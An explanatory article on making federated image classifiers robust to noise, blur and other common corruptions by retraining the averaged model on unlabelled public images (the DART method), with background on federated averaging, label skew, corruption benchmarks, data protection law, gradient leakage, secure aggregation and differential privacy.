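# Making a federated learning model robust to corrupted inputs using public data on the server

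## What does it mean for a federated model to be robust to corrupted inputs?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one model. The records stay where they are, often for legal reasons. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device learning, which can involve millions of phones, from cross-silo learning, which typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. Google uses cross-device learning for its Gboard keyboard.

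Image classifiers lose accuracy when a picture is noisy, blurred or taken in fog, and federated training alone does not prevent this. In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) propose that the server recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining the combined model on unlabeled public images.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google. A client is a device or institution that holds private data and trains a copy of the model on it. The global model is the single model that the server makes from the clients' copies. Training proceeds in rounds:

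1. The server picks a random sample of clients.
2. The server sends them the current global model.
3. Each sampled client trains its copy on its own labelled data, for one or several passes.
4. The clients send their changed copies back.
5. The server averages the copies, parameter by parameter, and the result is the new global model.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Clients with more data count for more in the average. If client k has n_k training examples, and the clients in the round have n examples between them, then

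new value = sum over clients of (n_k / n) × (client k's value).

Suppose a parameter is 0.40 in the global model. Client A trains on 300 images and moves its copy of the parameter to 0.60. Client B trains on 100 images and moves its copy to 0.20. The server weights each copy by its client's share of the images and computes (300/400) × 0.60 + (100/400) × 0.20 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. An unweighted average would have left the parameter at 0.40. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter, and even a small digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 parameters.

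The average of two neural networks may not work well as a network. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two models on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 gives the models the same starting values in every round.

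Bekdache and Shanbhag simulate 100 clients over 1,000 rounds. In each round, 10% of the clients take part, and each makes one pass over its local data. This is small compared with a deployment on phones, which Avent and colleagues put at 50 to 5,000 devices per round, but about the size of a large cross-silo project.

### Label skew and the Dirichlet parameter

Clients rarely hold the same mix of classes. One hospital may see mostly one type of kidney stone, and one person's phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs. Label skew is the degree to which these mixes differ between clients. It hurts federated averaging because local training shifts each client's copy of the model towards the classes that client holds, and averaging copies that have shifted in different directions may produce a model that classifies none of the classes well.

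To study the effect, researchers deliberately divide an ordinary dataset unevenly. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) does this with CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each of 100 clients gets 500 training images. Each client's class shares are drawn separately from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A single number, the Dirichlet parameter, controls how uneven the shares are. As it grows towards infinity, all clients have the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

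The size of the effect follows from the formula for the variance of a Dirichlet distribution. In the set-up of Hsu and colleagues, a class makes up 10% of a client's images on average, with a standard deviation of 30/√(α + 1) percentage points, where α is the Dirichlet parameter. The standard deviation is 3 points when α is 100, so a client typically has between 35 and 65 images of each class. It is 21 points when α is 1 and 29 points when α is 0.1, close to the 30 points it would be if every client had only one class. *DART* and *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) both include α values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1.

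Papers differ in how they draw the shares. *FedAgain* (Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues, 2026) divides each class's images among the clients, rather than dividing each client's images among the classes, so clients also end up with different numbers of images. The same parameter value may therefore not produce exactly the same skew in two papers.

Hsu and colleagues found that accuracy changed most at the low end of the scale. With five clients per round, federated averaging fell to around 35% on heavily skewed data, against 86.0% for ordinary training on pooled data. A modified server update, which carries over part of the previous rounds' changes, kept accuracy above 75%. Bekdache and Shanbhag found the same sharp drop. In their experiments, plain federated averaging correctly classified 90.3% of undamaged test images at a Dirichlet parameter of 100, 89.5% at 10 and 87.8% at 1. At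 0.1 it classified only 49.0% correctly, with the result varying by about 15 points either way, so skewed data is a more serious problem for that model than blur.

### Output probabilities, teachers and students

A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, but the smaller probabilities carry information too. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, for which a good model may assign a very low probability to "garbage truck", but one still many times higher than the probability it assigns to "carrot".

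Distillation uses this by training a student model to reproduce the probabilities that an already trained teacher model computes for a set of images. The images need no labels because the teacher's output takes the place of the correct answer.

### Common corruptions and three ways to test for them

A common corruption degrades an input without anyone intending harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, list everyday examples, including Gaussian noise from low light, motion blur from quick camera movement, frost from ice crystals on a lens, and blocky artefacts from JPEG compression. Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share for corrupted test images, averaged over the kinds of corruption in the test.

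CIFAR-10-C is the most widely used of the three test sets relevant here. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying corruption filters to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. The main set has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They added one extra type per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15. Bekdache and Shanbhag report results on all 19 types.

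The test is only meaningful if the corruptions are new to the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on them, and *AugMix* (2019), which introduced a popular way of altering training images to make models more robust, leaves the 15 main corruptions out of its alterations. Even with this precaution, a model can in effect train for the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained models on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture. None of the training images had motion blur, yet the models became much better at handling it, because the overlaid copies look like a blurred picture.

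Mintun and colleagues responded with a second test set, CIFAR-10-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They built 30 new corruptions, including checkerboard patterns and sparkles, and used a neural network's internal features to measure how much each differed from the existing ones. They kept the ten that differed most while keeping the new set about as hard as the old one for a model with only standard training. They fixed this method before looking at how any robust training technique performed, so the set does not single out a particular technique. A standard model has an error rate of 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.1% on C-bar. With AugMix, the error is 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on C-bar, so about 70% of AugMix's benefit carries over to unfamiliar corruptions. Because DART alters its public images with AugMix, its C-bar score is the better guide to how it handles corruptions that nobody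 anticipated.

CIFAR-10-P measures whether predictions stay stable under very small changes. Each test image becomes a sequence of frames, for instance one in which the picture grows slightly brighter from frame to frame, and there are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is the fraction of steps at which the predicted class changes. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The measure ignores the correct label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every frame gets a perfect score. A low value is therefore good only if the model is also accurate. In the experiments of Bekdache and Shanbhag, the lowest flip probability, 3.0%, belongs to FedDyn, a variant of federated averaging, at the most extreme label skew, where its clean accuracy is only 34.7%.

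### The damage to an untreated model

Bekdache and Shanbhag trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, by plain federated averaging on nearly even data (Dirichlet parameter 100). Its clean accuracy was 90.3%. On CIFAR-10-C its robust accuracy was 70.5%, which means that about three images in ten came out wrong instead of one in ten. On C-bar it scored 69.0%, and its flip probability on CIFAR-10-P was 4.9%. The average hides large differences between corruptions:

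| Group | Accuracy of the untreated model by corruption (%) | Group average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 47.8, impulse 55.6, shot 58.3, speckle 60.6 | 55.6 |
| Blur | glass 46.0, Gaussian 67.6, zoom 71.6, motion 71.8, defocus 75.8 | 66.6 |
| Weather | frost 72.2, snow 75.2, spatter 79.6, fog 82.5, brightness 88.9 | 79.7 |
| Digital | contrast 68.2, pixelation 73.2, JPEG 77.7, elastic 79.2, saturation 87.1 | 77.1 |

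A change in brightness lowers the model's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Gaussian noise and glass blur, the effect of looking through frosted glass, each reduce it to below 50%. So an operator whose cameras work at night should expect accuracy much closer to 48% than to 70%. Using 19 corruption types rather than 15 matters less, since the average over the main 15 alone is 69.6%.

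Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to these weaknesses. Accuracy varied between repeated training runs by about 0.9 points either way on clean images, but by 6.6 points under Gaussian noise. FedNova, another variant of federated averaging, had lower clean accuracy (86.5%) but did better under Gaussian noise (56.4%), so an operator who compared the two only on clean images would choose the less accurate one for a noisy camera.

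### Three problems that share the name "robustness"

The problem above arises when the model is in use. The clients were honest and their training images were clean, but the trained model still failed on noisy images. Much of the literature on robust federated learning deals with other kinds of failure, and a method that addresses one kind may not help with another.

Research on robustness in federated learning more often deals with corrupted or malicious training data. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* and define robustness as the ability to withstand threats and adverse conditions, or to recover from them. Most of the threats to accuracy in their survey occur during training, such as when a client deliberately swaps labels or sends back a manipulated model. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues recently designed a defence called FedAgain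 for hospitals that jointly train a model to identify kidney stones. Before local training, each client measures the global model's error on its own validation images. The server then measures how far the client's returned copy has moved from the global model. When it averages the copies, it weights each client roughly in inverse proportion to the product of the error and the distance. A client with an error of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 counts about one and a half times as much as a client with an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6.

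Such weighting limits the harm a bad client can do to the global model, but it helps little when all the clients are good, as in the experiment above. Bekdache and Shanbhag likewise distinguish their work from research on clients that inject corrupted data. They want the model to handle corruptions that were absent from its training data.

Adversarial examples, like common corruptions, affect a model in use, but they come from an attacker who looks for a small change to the image that makes this particular model fail. A person would often hardly notice the change. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over damage that occurs without regard to the model, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A model with high average accuracy on corrupted images can therefore still fail badly under an adversarial change.

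Robustness to corruption and robustness to adversarial attack are somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken. The defence still lowered the model's flip probability by 41% in relative terms on a perturbation test like CIFAR-10-P. Because the model became more stable under ordinary disturbances while remaining vulnerable to attack, a high score on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-10-P is not evidence of safety against attack.

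## Why does the server have no access to the clients' data?

The data stays with the clients for several reasons, which apply to different parties. For example, hospitals in Madrid, Lyon and Boston might want to train a model to find tumours on scans, with a software company in Boston running the server. Each hospital may see too few patients with a rare disease to train a good model alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) describe such a project, on brain tumours, in *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025). No single site had enough data, partly because the disease varies so much and laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently.

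### Which reason binds whom

The Madrid and Lyon hospitals fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, so a hospital would struggle to justify giving a company a full copy of its scans if the model can learn without one. The principle of purpose limitation bars a hospital that collected scans to treat patients from reusing them for an incompatible purpose, although the GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. Health data are also a special category that organisations may process only under certain exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent. These rules also apply to training inside the hospital. As EDPS and AEPD point out, federated learning reduces what a client sends to others but not the amount of data it uses locally.

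The Boston hospital must follow HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It may share records for treatment without asking the patient. To share them for research, it normally needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board, unless it removes identifying details. The hospital could therefore lawfully send de-identified scans to the server, but scans from Madrid with the same details removed might still count as personal data under the GDPR.

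Sending scans from Madrid to Boston would also mean exporting personal data. The GDPR allows exports to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, or under safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) names Brazil's LGPD and China's PIPL among the other laws that restrict such exports. Federated learning avoids exporting the scans, but the server still receives model updates. If those updates count as personal data, every round of training involves an export too.

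Contracts and consent forms can forbid sharing data even when the law allows it. A hospital may have promised patients that their scans will stay in the hospital, or a drug company that paid for a trial may control the images from it. Removing patients' names does not release the parties from these terms. Owners may also want to protect their intellectual property. A collection of scans with radiologists' annotations is expensive to make, so its owner may not want to hand over a copy. Drug companies may want to keep their lists of chemical compounds secret from each other, even though the lists contain no personal data.

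User trust matters most for phones. People could consent to uploading voice recordings, but many would refuse. EDPS and AEPD give speech models on phones and smart watches as an example of federated learning. Patients also have reason to worry about central databases, since breaches exposed more than 133 million healthcare records in 2023, according to Freire and colleagues. Without a central store, a single breach is unlikely to reach all the training data.

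Federated learning reduces the amount of data sent over the network in some cases and increases it in others. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 MB, so 10,000 scans take up about 1.6 TB. A ResNet-18, the network that Bekdache and Shanbhag use, has about 11 million parameters and takes up about 45 MB. A hospital that downloads and uploads it 1,000 times moves 90 GB, under 6% of the size of the scans. With small images, federated learning can move more data than uploading the images would. The 500 CIFAR-10 images that each client holds in the set-up of Hsu and colleagues take up 1.5 MB, but a client that takes part in 100 rounds uploads 4.5 GB of ResNet-18 copies. For phones with small datasets, federated learning therefore usually adds traffic, and the reason to use it has to be privacy.

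### What regulators say about federated learning

Regulators encourage federated learning but do not exempt it from data protection law. The EDPS and the AEPD say it fits well with data minimisation and purpose limitation, but that personal data may still be present on the client's device, in the updates it sends, and in the finished model. They warn operators not to assume that the updates or the model are anonymous. Operators have to assess this case by case when they design the system, add safeguards if someone could reconstruct personal data, and inform the people concerned of the risk. The document is a technical briefing and does not set out formal EDPS policy.

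The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warns in its guidance page *Federated learning* that local models can still contain personal information and that updates may indirectly expose the data used to compute them. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit cautions in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) that such privacy technologies are "not a silver bullet" and that the processing must still be lawful.

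The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports the opinion's main conclusion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. According to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, and unlikely that anyone could extract their data by querying it. The opinion does not bind companies, but national regulators will probably follow it.

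If using a model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use. In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) concluded that in that case even unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. If the model contains personal data, the server passes that data to the participating clients each time it sends them a new global model. In *AI and federated learning*, the law firm Hogan Lovells applies the same case-by-case assessment to the updates. It adds that participants may be joint controllers, who share legal responsibility for the processing. In the example, the Madrid hospital might then share responsibility for what the company in Boston does with the updates.

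### Has the EU changed its definition of personal data?

The GDPR treats information as personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow this definition in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposed test, which appears in comments that member states sent to the Council of the EU (2026), information is not personal data for an organisation that lacks means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. The same model update could then be personal data for the hospital that made it but not for the company that runs the server.

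The Commission based its proposal on a September 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. A February 2026 draft had already removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The member states confirmed the removal in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The EDPB and the EDPS had also objected to the Commission's text, and the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

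The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, so it cannot begin negotiating with the member states. Its members presented a first draft report on 13 July, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). They were still discussing the package on 17 November, when Turki (2026) published *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. An operator planning a system now should therefore work with the old definition. Under the court's ruling, an operator may still be able to argue that updates are not personal data for a server that cannot trace them to anyone. For hospitals, another part of the member states' position could matter more than the definition, because it would allow sensitive data to be used for AI training under new safeguards.

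### What a model update can reveal

Some information about the scans leaves the hospital even though the scans stay there. Freire and colleagues write that federated averaging preserves privacy only "in the weak sense that the server never observes raw data". Each training step moves the model's parameters by a small multiple of the gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is a list of numbers that give how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The server has both the model it sent out and the copy that came back, so it can compute the difference between them. That difference depends on the client's images, and in a gradient inversion attack the attacker tries to reconstruct the images from it.

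In the simplest case the attacker needs only division. Suppose that one unit of the network reads the pixels x1, x2, x3 directly and computes

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + b.

If e is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the gradient for b is e, and the gradient for each weight is e times the pixel it multiplies. Each pixel is therefore the gradient for its weight divided by the gradient for b. For example, if the pixels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and e is 0.4, the gradients for the weights are 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20, and dividing these by 0.4 recovers the exact pixels.

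This calculation fails when the client trains on two images at once, because their gradients add up. Suppose a pixel is 0.9 in one image, with e = 0.4, and 0.1 in the other, with e = 0.2. The gradient for the weight is 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, and the gradient for b is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.63, which matches neither image.

Most image networks, including ResNet-18, also begin with layers that apply the same weights across the whole picture, so an attacker has to search for the client's images instead. The attacker starts from a random picture, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the picture until that gradient resembles the client's. The search gets harder with more images and with more training steps between reports to the server. A client that goes through 500 images in batches of 50 takes ten steps, and the server receives only the total change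 in the weights.

A client's update can reveal the classes of its images more easily than their pixels. In the final layer of a standard classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's bias is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. For a single image, the gradient is therefore negative only for the correct class. Averaged over many images, it is negative for classes that are more common than the model predicted. An update from a hospital that mostly treats a few conditions could therefore reveal which ones, even if the server can't recover any scans.

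EDPS and AEPD judge that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated, works for only a fraction of the data, and may be impossible in most cases. They give no figure for that fraction, which depends on the set-up. Their judgement suggests that the typical scan in a large batch is at low risk, but a hospital has to protect every patient, including those whose scans are easier to recover. EDPS and AEPD also consider a client's own copy of the model more revealing than the global model, because the client has just trained it on local data alone.

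The risk also depends on whether the server is honest. According to Raj and colleagues, a hostile server can manipulate the global model and, without secure aggregation, inspect each client's update. Such a server could choose parameters that make individual images easier to recover, so results for an honest server may understate the risk.

An attacker may be able to learn private information without recovering an image. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If every patient in the training data had a brain tumour, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack can also work on the finished model, so both the company that runs the server and people who use the model could attempt it.

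### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the secret numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

In the earlier example of federated averaging, client A had 300 images and a parameter value of 0.60, and client B had 100 images and a value of 0.20. Each client multiplies its value by its number of images, which gives 180 for A and 20 for B. If their secret number is 57, A adds it and sends 237, and B subtracts it and sends −37. The server adds these to get 200 and divides by 400 images to get 0.50, the same as before. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that each number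 on its own looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the secret numbers of clients that drop out partway through a round.

The protection is weak when there are few clients. If A knows that the new value is 0.50 and that there are 400 images, it can multiply them to get the sum, 200, then subtract its own 180 to find B's contribution. With three hospitals, two could combine their contributions to find the third's in the same way. The server can still attempt gradient inversion on the sum, although it then has to separate the images of all the clients.

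Secure aggregation also makes it harder to detect bad clients. FedAgain, the defence by Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues, depends on how far each client's copy has moved from the global model, which the server cannot measure if it sees only the sum of the updates. The EDPS and AEPD list secure aggregation as a safeguard for confidentiality, and screening individual updates as a defence against false data. An operator cannot simply combine the two, because the basic form of secure aggregation hides the updates the server would need to screen.

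### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation does not limit how much the sum, or the finished model, reveals about one person. Differential privacy does. A training procedure M that involves randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If δ is zero, an attacker who is 50% sure that a certain scan was in the training data can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure after seeing the model. This limit is 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5, so a system with a large ε can satisfy the definition and still offer very little protection.

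To meet the bound, the operator caps how much each record can change an update and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. The noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and the privacy loss accumulates over the rounds. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a client that takes part in 100 rounds at 0.05 each reaches a total of 5. More refined accounting can give a lower total for the same noise. Retraining the model on public images, or processing it in any other way that uses no private data, does not weaken the bound.

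The operator also has to decide what counts as one record. If each scan is a record, a patient with three scans gets a weaker guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the maximum factor is about 20 instead of 2.7. For phones, it makes more sense to treat all of a user's data as one record.

Whether the clients have to trust the server depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after averaging, the clients have to trust the server with their exact updates. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, they don't have to trust the server, but the total noise is much larger and the model is less accurate. Combining noise with secure aggregation avoids much of this loss of accuracy. Each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server can recover only the sum of the updates, which contains the noise from all the clients.

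## How does the server make the model robust with unlabelled public images?

A server that receives only the average of the clients' models can still retrain that average if it has images of its own. In DART (Data-Agnostic Robust Training), the server uses unlabelled public images from a different source than the clients' data. In the main experiments of Bekdache and Shanbhag, the clients hold CIFAR-10 and the server holds either CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of the same size in 100 other categories, or Tiny ImageNet. Both server datasets come with labels, but the server ignores them. The paper appears in the June 2026 proceedings listed on CVF's *The 5th Workshop on Federated Learning for Computer Vision* (2026).

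### One run of DART

For the first 199 rounds, nothing differs from ordinary federated averaging. Round 200 goes as follows:

1. The sampled clients train and the server averages their copies, as in any other round.
2. The server duplicates the average. One duplicate, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, is the one the server will change.
3. The server retrains the student on the public images and on altered versions of them.
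4. The student becomes the new global model, and the server sends it to the clients in the next round.

The clients then train normally until round 400, when the server runs DART again with a new teacher made from that round's average. The last run is in round 1,000, the final round, so no client trains the model further on clean images alone after the server retrains it.

The clients need no new software and do no extra work, since they receive a model of the same size and shape as before. DART also doesn't depend on how the server combines the copies. Bekdache and Shanbhag add it to FedDyn, FedNova and FedProx as well as to plain federated averaging. (FedProx adds a term to the clients' local training to cope better with uneven data.)

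Retraining on public images at the server predates DART. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) proposed FedDF, which uses all the clients' models from a round together as the teacher. For each public image, the server runs every client's model, averages their class scores and trains one student model to match the resulting probabilities. FedDF was designed to merge models better, and "robust" in the title does not refer to noise or blur. In one test with 20 clients and very skewed data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), FedDF took about 39 rounds to reach 75% clean accuracy, while federated averaging took about 325.

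Distillation serves different purposes in FedDF and DART. In FedDF it improves the model, because a group of models can be more accurate than a single model made by averaging their parameters. In DART the student starts out identical to the teacher, so distillation alone cannot improve it. Distillation only limits how far the student changes, and the gain in robustness has to come from the other part of the loss. DART also needs only the averaged model, so the server can run it under secure aggregation, whereas FedDF needs each client's model separately.

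### How AugMix alters an image

The server needs versions of each public image that look different but show the same thing. It makes them with AugMix, which combines simple operations at random. The version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has nine basic operations: rotating, shearing (slanting) along either axis, shifting along either axis, posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), solarizing (inverting the brightest pixels), and two ways of stretching the range of brightness. The operations are mild at the default strength, rotating an image by at most 6.7 degrees and shifting a 32-pixel-wide image by at most 2.4 pixels.

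To alter an image, the server picks three operations at random and applies either the first, the first two or all three in sequence. The result is one chain. The server makes three chains, each starting from the original image, and mixes their outputs pixel by pixel. It then blends the mixture with the original:

altered image = b × original + (1 − b) × (w1 × chain 1 + w2 × chain 2 + w3 × chain 3).

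The weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to one and come from a Dirichlet distribution. With the standard AugMix parameter of 1, every way of dividing the total among the three chains is equally likely. The original image's share, b, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so an altered image is half original on average.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 in the original and 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 in the three chains. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the pixel's brightness in the mixture is 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.39. If b is 0.4, its brightness in the altered image is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.474.

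Applying many operations in sequence gives more variety but can quickly make a picture unrealistic. If the sequences are short, a network may memorise the small set of alterations and gain little on new ones. Mixing solves this by combining three chains of up to three operations each. The short chains keep the picture recognisable, and combining them restores the variety. Nine operations allow 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 different chains, not counting variations in strength.

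*AugMix* measured how much each part of its method reduces errors when a network trains on labelled CIFAR-10 images. A Wide ResNet, a broader relative of ResNet-18, had an error rate of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C after standard training. The error fell to 17.0% with a single random chain per image and to 13.1% with mixed chains. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions on an image and its altered versions, reduced it to 11.2%.

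The last version matters most for DART because its loss compares the network's prediction with the correct label only for the unaltered image. The altered images are used only in the consistency loss, which needs no labels. DART keeps this structure and uses a teacher in place of the remaining labels.

By default, the PyTorch version also changes brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. *AugMix* leaves these changes out because they overlap with the test corruptions, so a researcher who tries to reproduce the results with the default setting would get a misleadingly high score on CIFAR-10-C. An operator who only wants a model that works in bad light doesn't have that reason to exclude them.

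### The two losses

Both of DART's losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over classes of p × ln(p / q).

It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows large when q gives a very low probability to a class that is likely under p.

The distillation loss compares the teacher with the student on the unaltered public image:

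distillation loss = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities).

The consistency loss involves only the student. The server runs the student on the original image and on two altered versions, which gives three sets of probabilities, p0, p1 and p2. It computes their mean, m, and then the average divergence from that mean:

consistency loss = [KL(p0 ‖ m) + KL(p1 ‖ m) + KL(p2 ‖ m)] / 3.

This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the three predictions equally. Unlike the KL divergence, it has an upper limit, which is ln 3 (about 1.10) for three predictions, so a single badly altered image cannot dominate a training step. In *AugMix*, comparing the original with only one altered version worked less well, and adding a third altered version helped only marginally.

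The server minimises the sum

total loss = distillation loss + loss weight × consistency loss,

averaged over a batch of public images. Bekdache and Shanbhag set the loss weight to 10. They write it as α, which is also their letter for the Dirichlet parameter and for the AugMix mixing parameter, so a reader of the paper has to tell the three apart by context.

The probabilities in these formulas always refer to the clients' classes, even when the public image shows something that belongs to none of them.

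### A worked example

Take a model with three classes and a single public image. At the first step of retraining, the student gives these probabilities:

- (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original image
- (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for one altered version
- (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for the other altered version

The student predicts the first class for the original but the second class for the last image, so a mild alteration has changed its prediction.

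The mean of the three is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence of the original's prediction from this mean is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085.

The middle prediction equals the mean, so its divergence is zero. The last prediction's divergence is about 0.083. The consistency loss is the average of the three divergences, about 0.056, and multiplying it by the loss weight of 10 gives about 0.56.

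The distillation loss is zero at this step, because the student is still a copy of the teacher and gives the same probabilities for the original image. The first change to the student therefore comes entirely from the consistency loss. After that, what happens depends on how the student's predictions come to agree. The table compares the starting point with three ways in which they could:

| Student's predictions | Distillation loss | 10 × consistency loss | Total |
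|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, as above | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for all three images | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for all three images | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for all three images | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency loss alone does not distinguish the last three rows. A student that gives every class the same probability for every image has zero consistency loss but is useless. The distillation loss does distinguish them, because it is zero only when the student still gives the teacher's probabilities for the original image. The total is zero only if the student also gives those probabilities for both altered versions. Bekdache and Shanbhag found that DART needs both losses, and that accuracy collapsed when they left out distillation.

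The two losses have opposing effects on the prediction for the original image. The consistency loss moves all three predictions towards their mean, including the original's, which was probably the best of the three. The distillation loss moves the original's prediction back towards the teacher's. Over many steps, the altered images' predictions should therefore shift towards the original's, rather than all three converging on their mean. The balance is imperfect because the network uses the same parameters for every image, so a change that improves the prediction for one image may slightly worsen the prediction for another. The model is therefore likely to lose some accuracy on clean images.

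DART can make the averaged model's predictions more stable, but its loss doesn't train the model to correct its mistakes on clean images. If the teacher's prediction for an image is wrong, a student that repeats it for every version of the image has a total loss of zero.

### The published settings

Bekdache and Shanbhag use the following settings in their main experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
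| Clients | 100, with 10 taking part in each round |
| Rounds | 1,000 |
| Training by each client | one pass over its data per round |
| Learning rate on the clients | 0.1 |
| DART runs | every 200 rounds, five in total |
| Learning rate on the server | 0.001 |
| Loss weight | 10 |
| AugMix chains per altered image | 3 |
| Passes over the public images | at most 200 per run |
| Early-stopping patience | 3 |

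The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so for the same gradient, a step on the server changes a parameter by one hundredth as much as a step on a client. Bekdache and Shanbhag say that starting from the teacher and taking small steps keeps the student's clean error close to the teacher's. The distillation loss starts at zero, so a large step could erase some of what the model learned from the clients' data before that loss has any effect.

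The server uses early stopping to decide how long each run lasts. It sets aside some of the public images and never trains on them. After each pass over the rest, it computes the total loss on the images it set aside and saves the student if that loss is at least as low as the lowest so far. When the loss stays above that minimum for several passes in a row, the server stops training and uses the saved student. For example, if the losses after five passes are 0.50, 0.41, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, the server keeps the student from the third pass. With a patience of 3, the pseudocode in the supplement by Bekdache and Shanbhag stops after two passes without improvement, although many programmers would expect it to stop after three.

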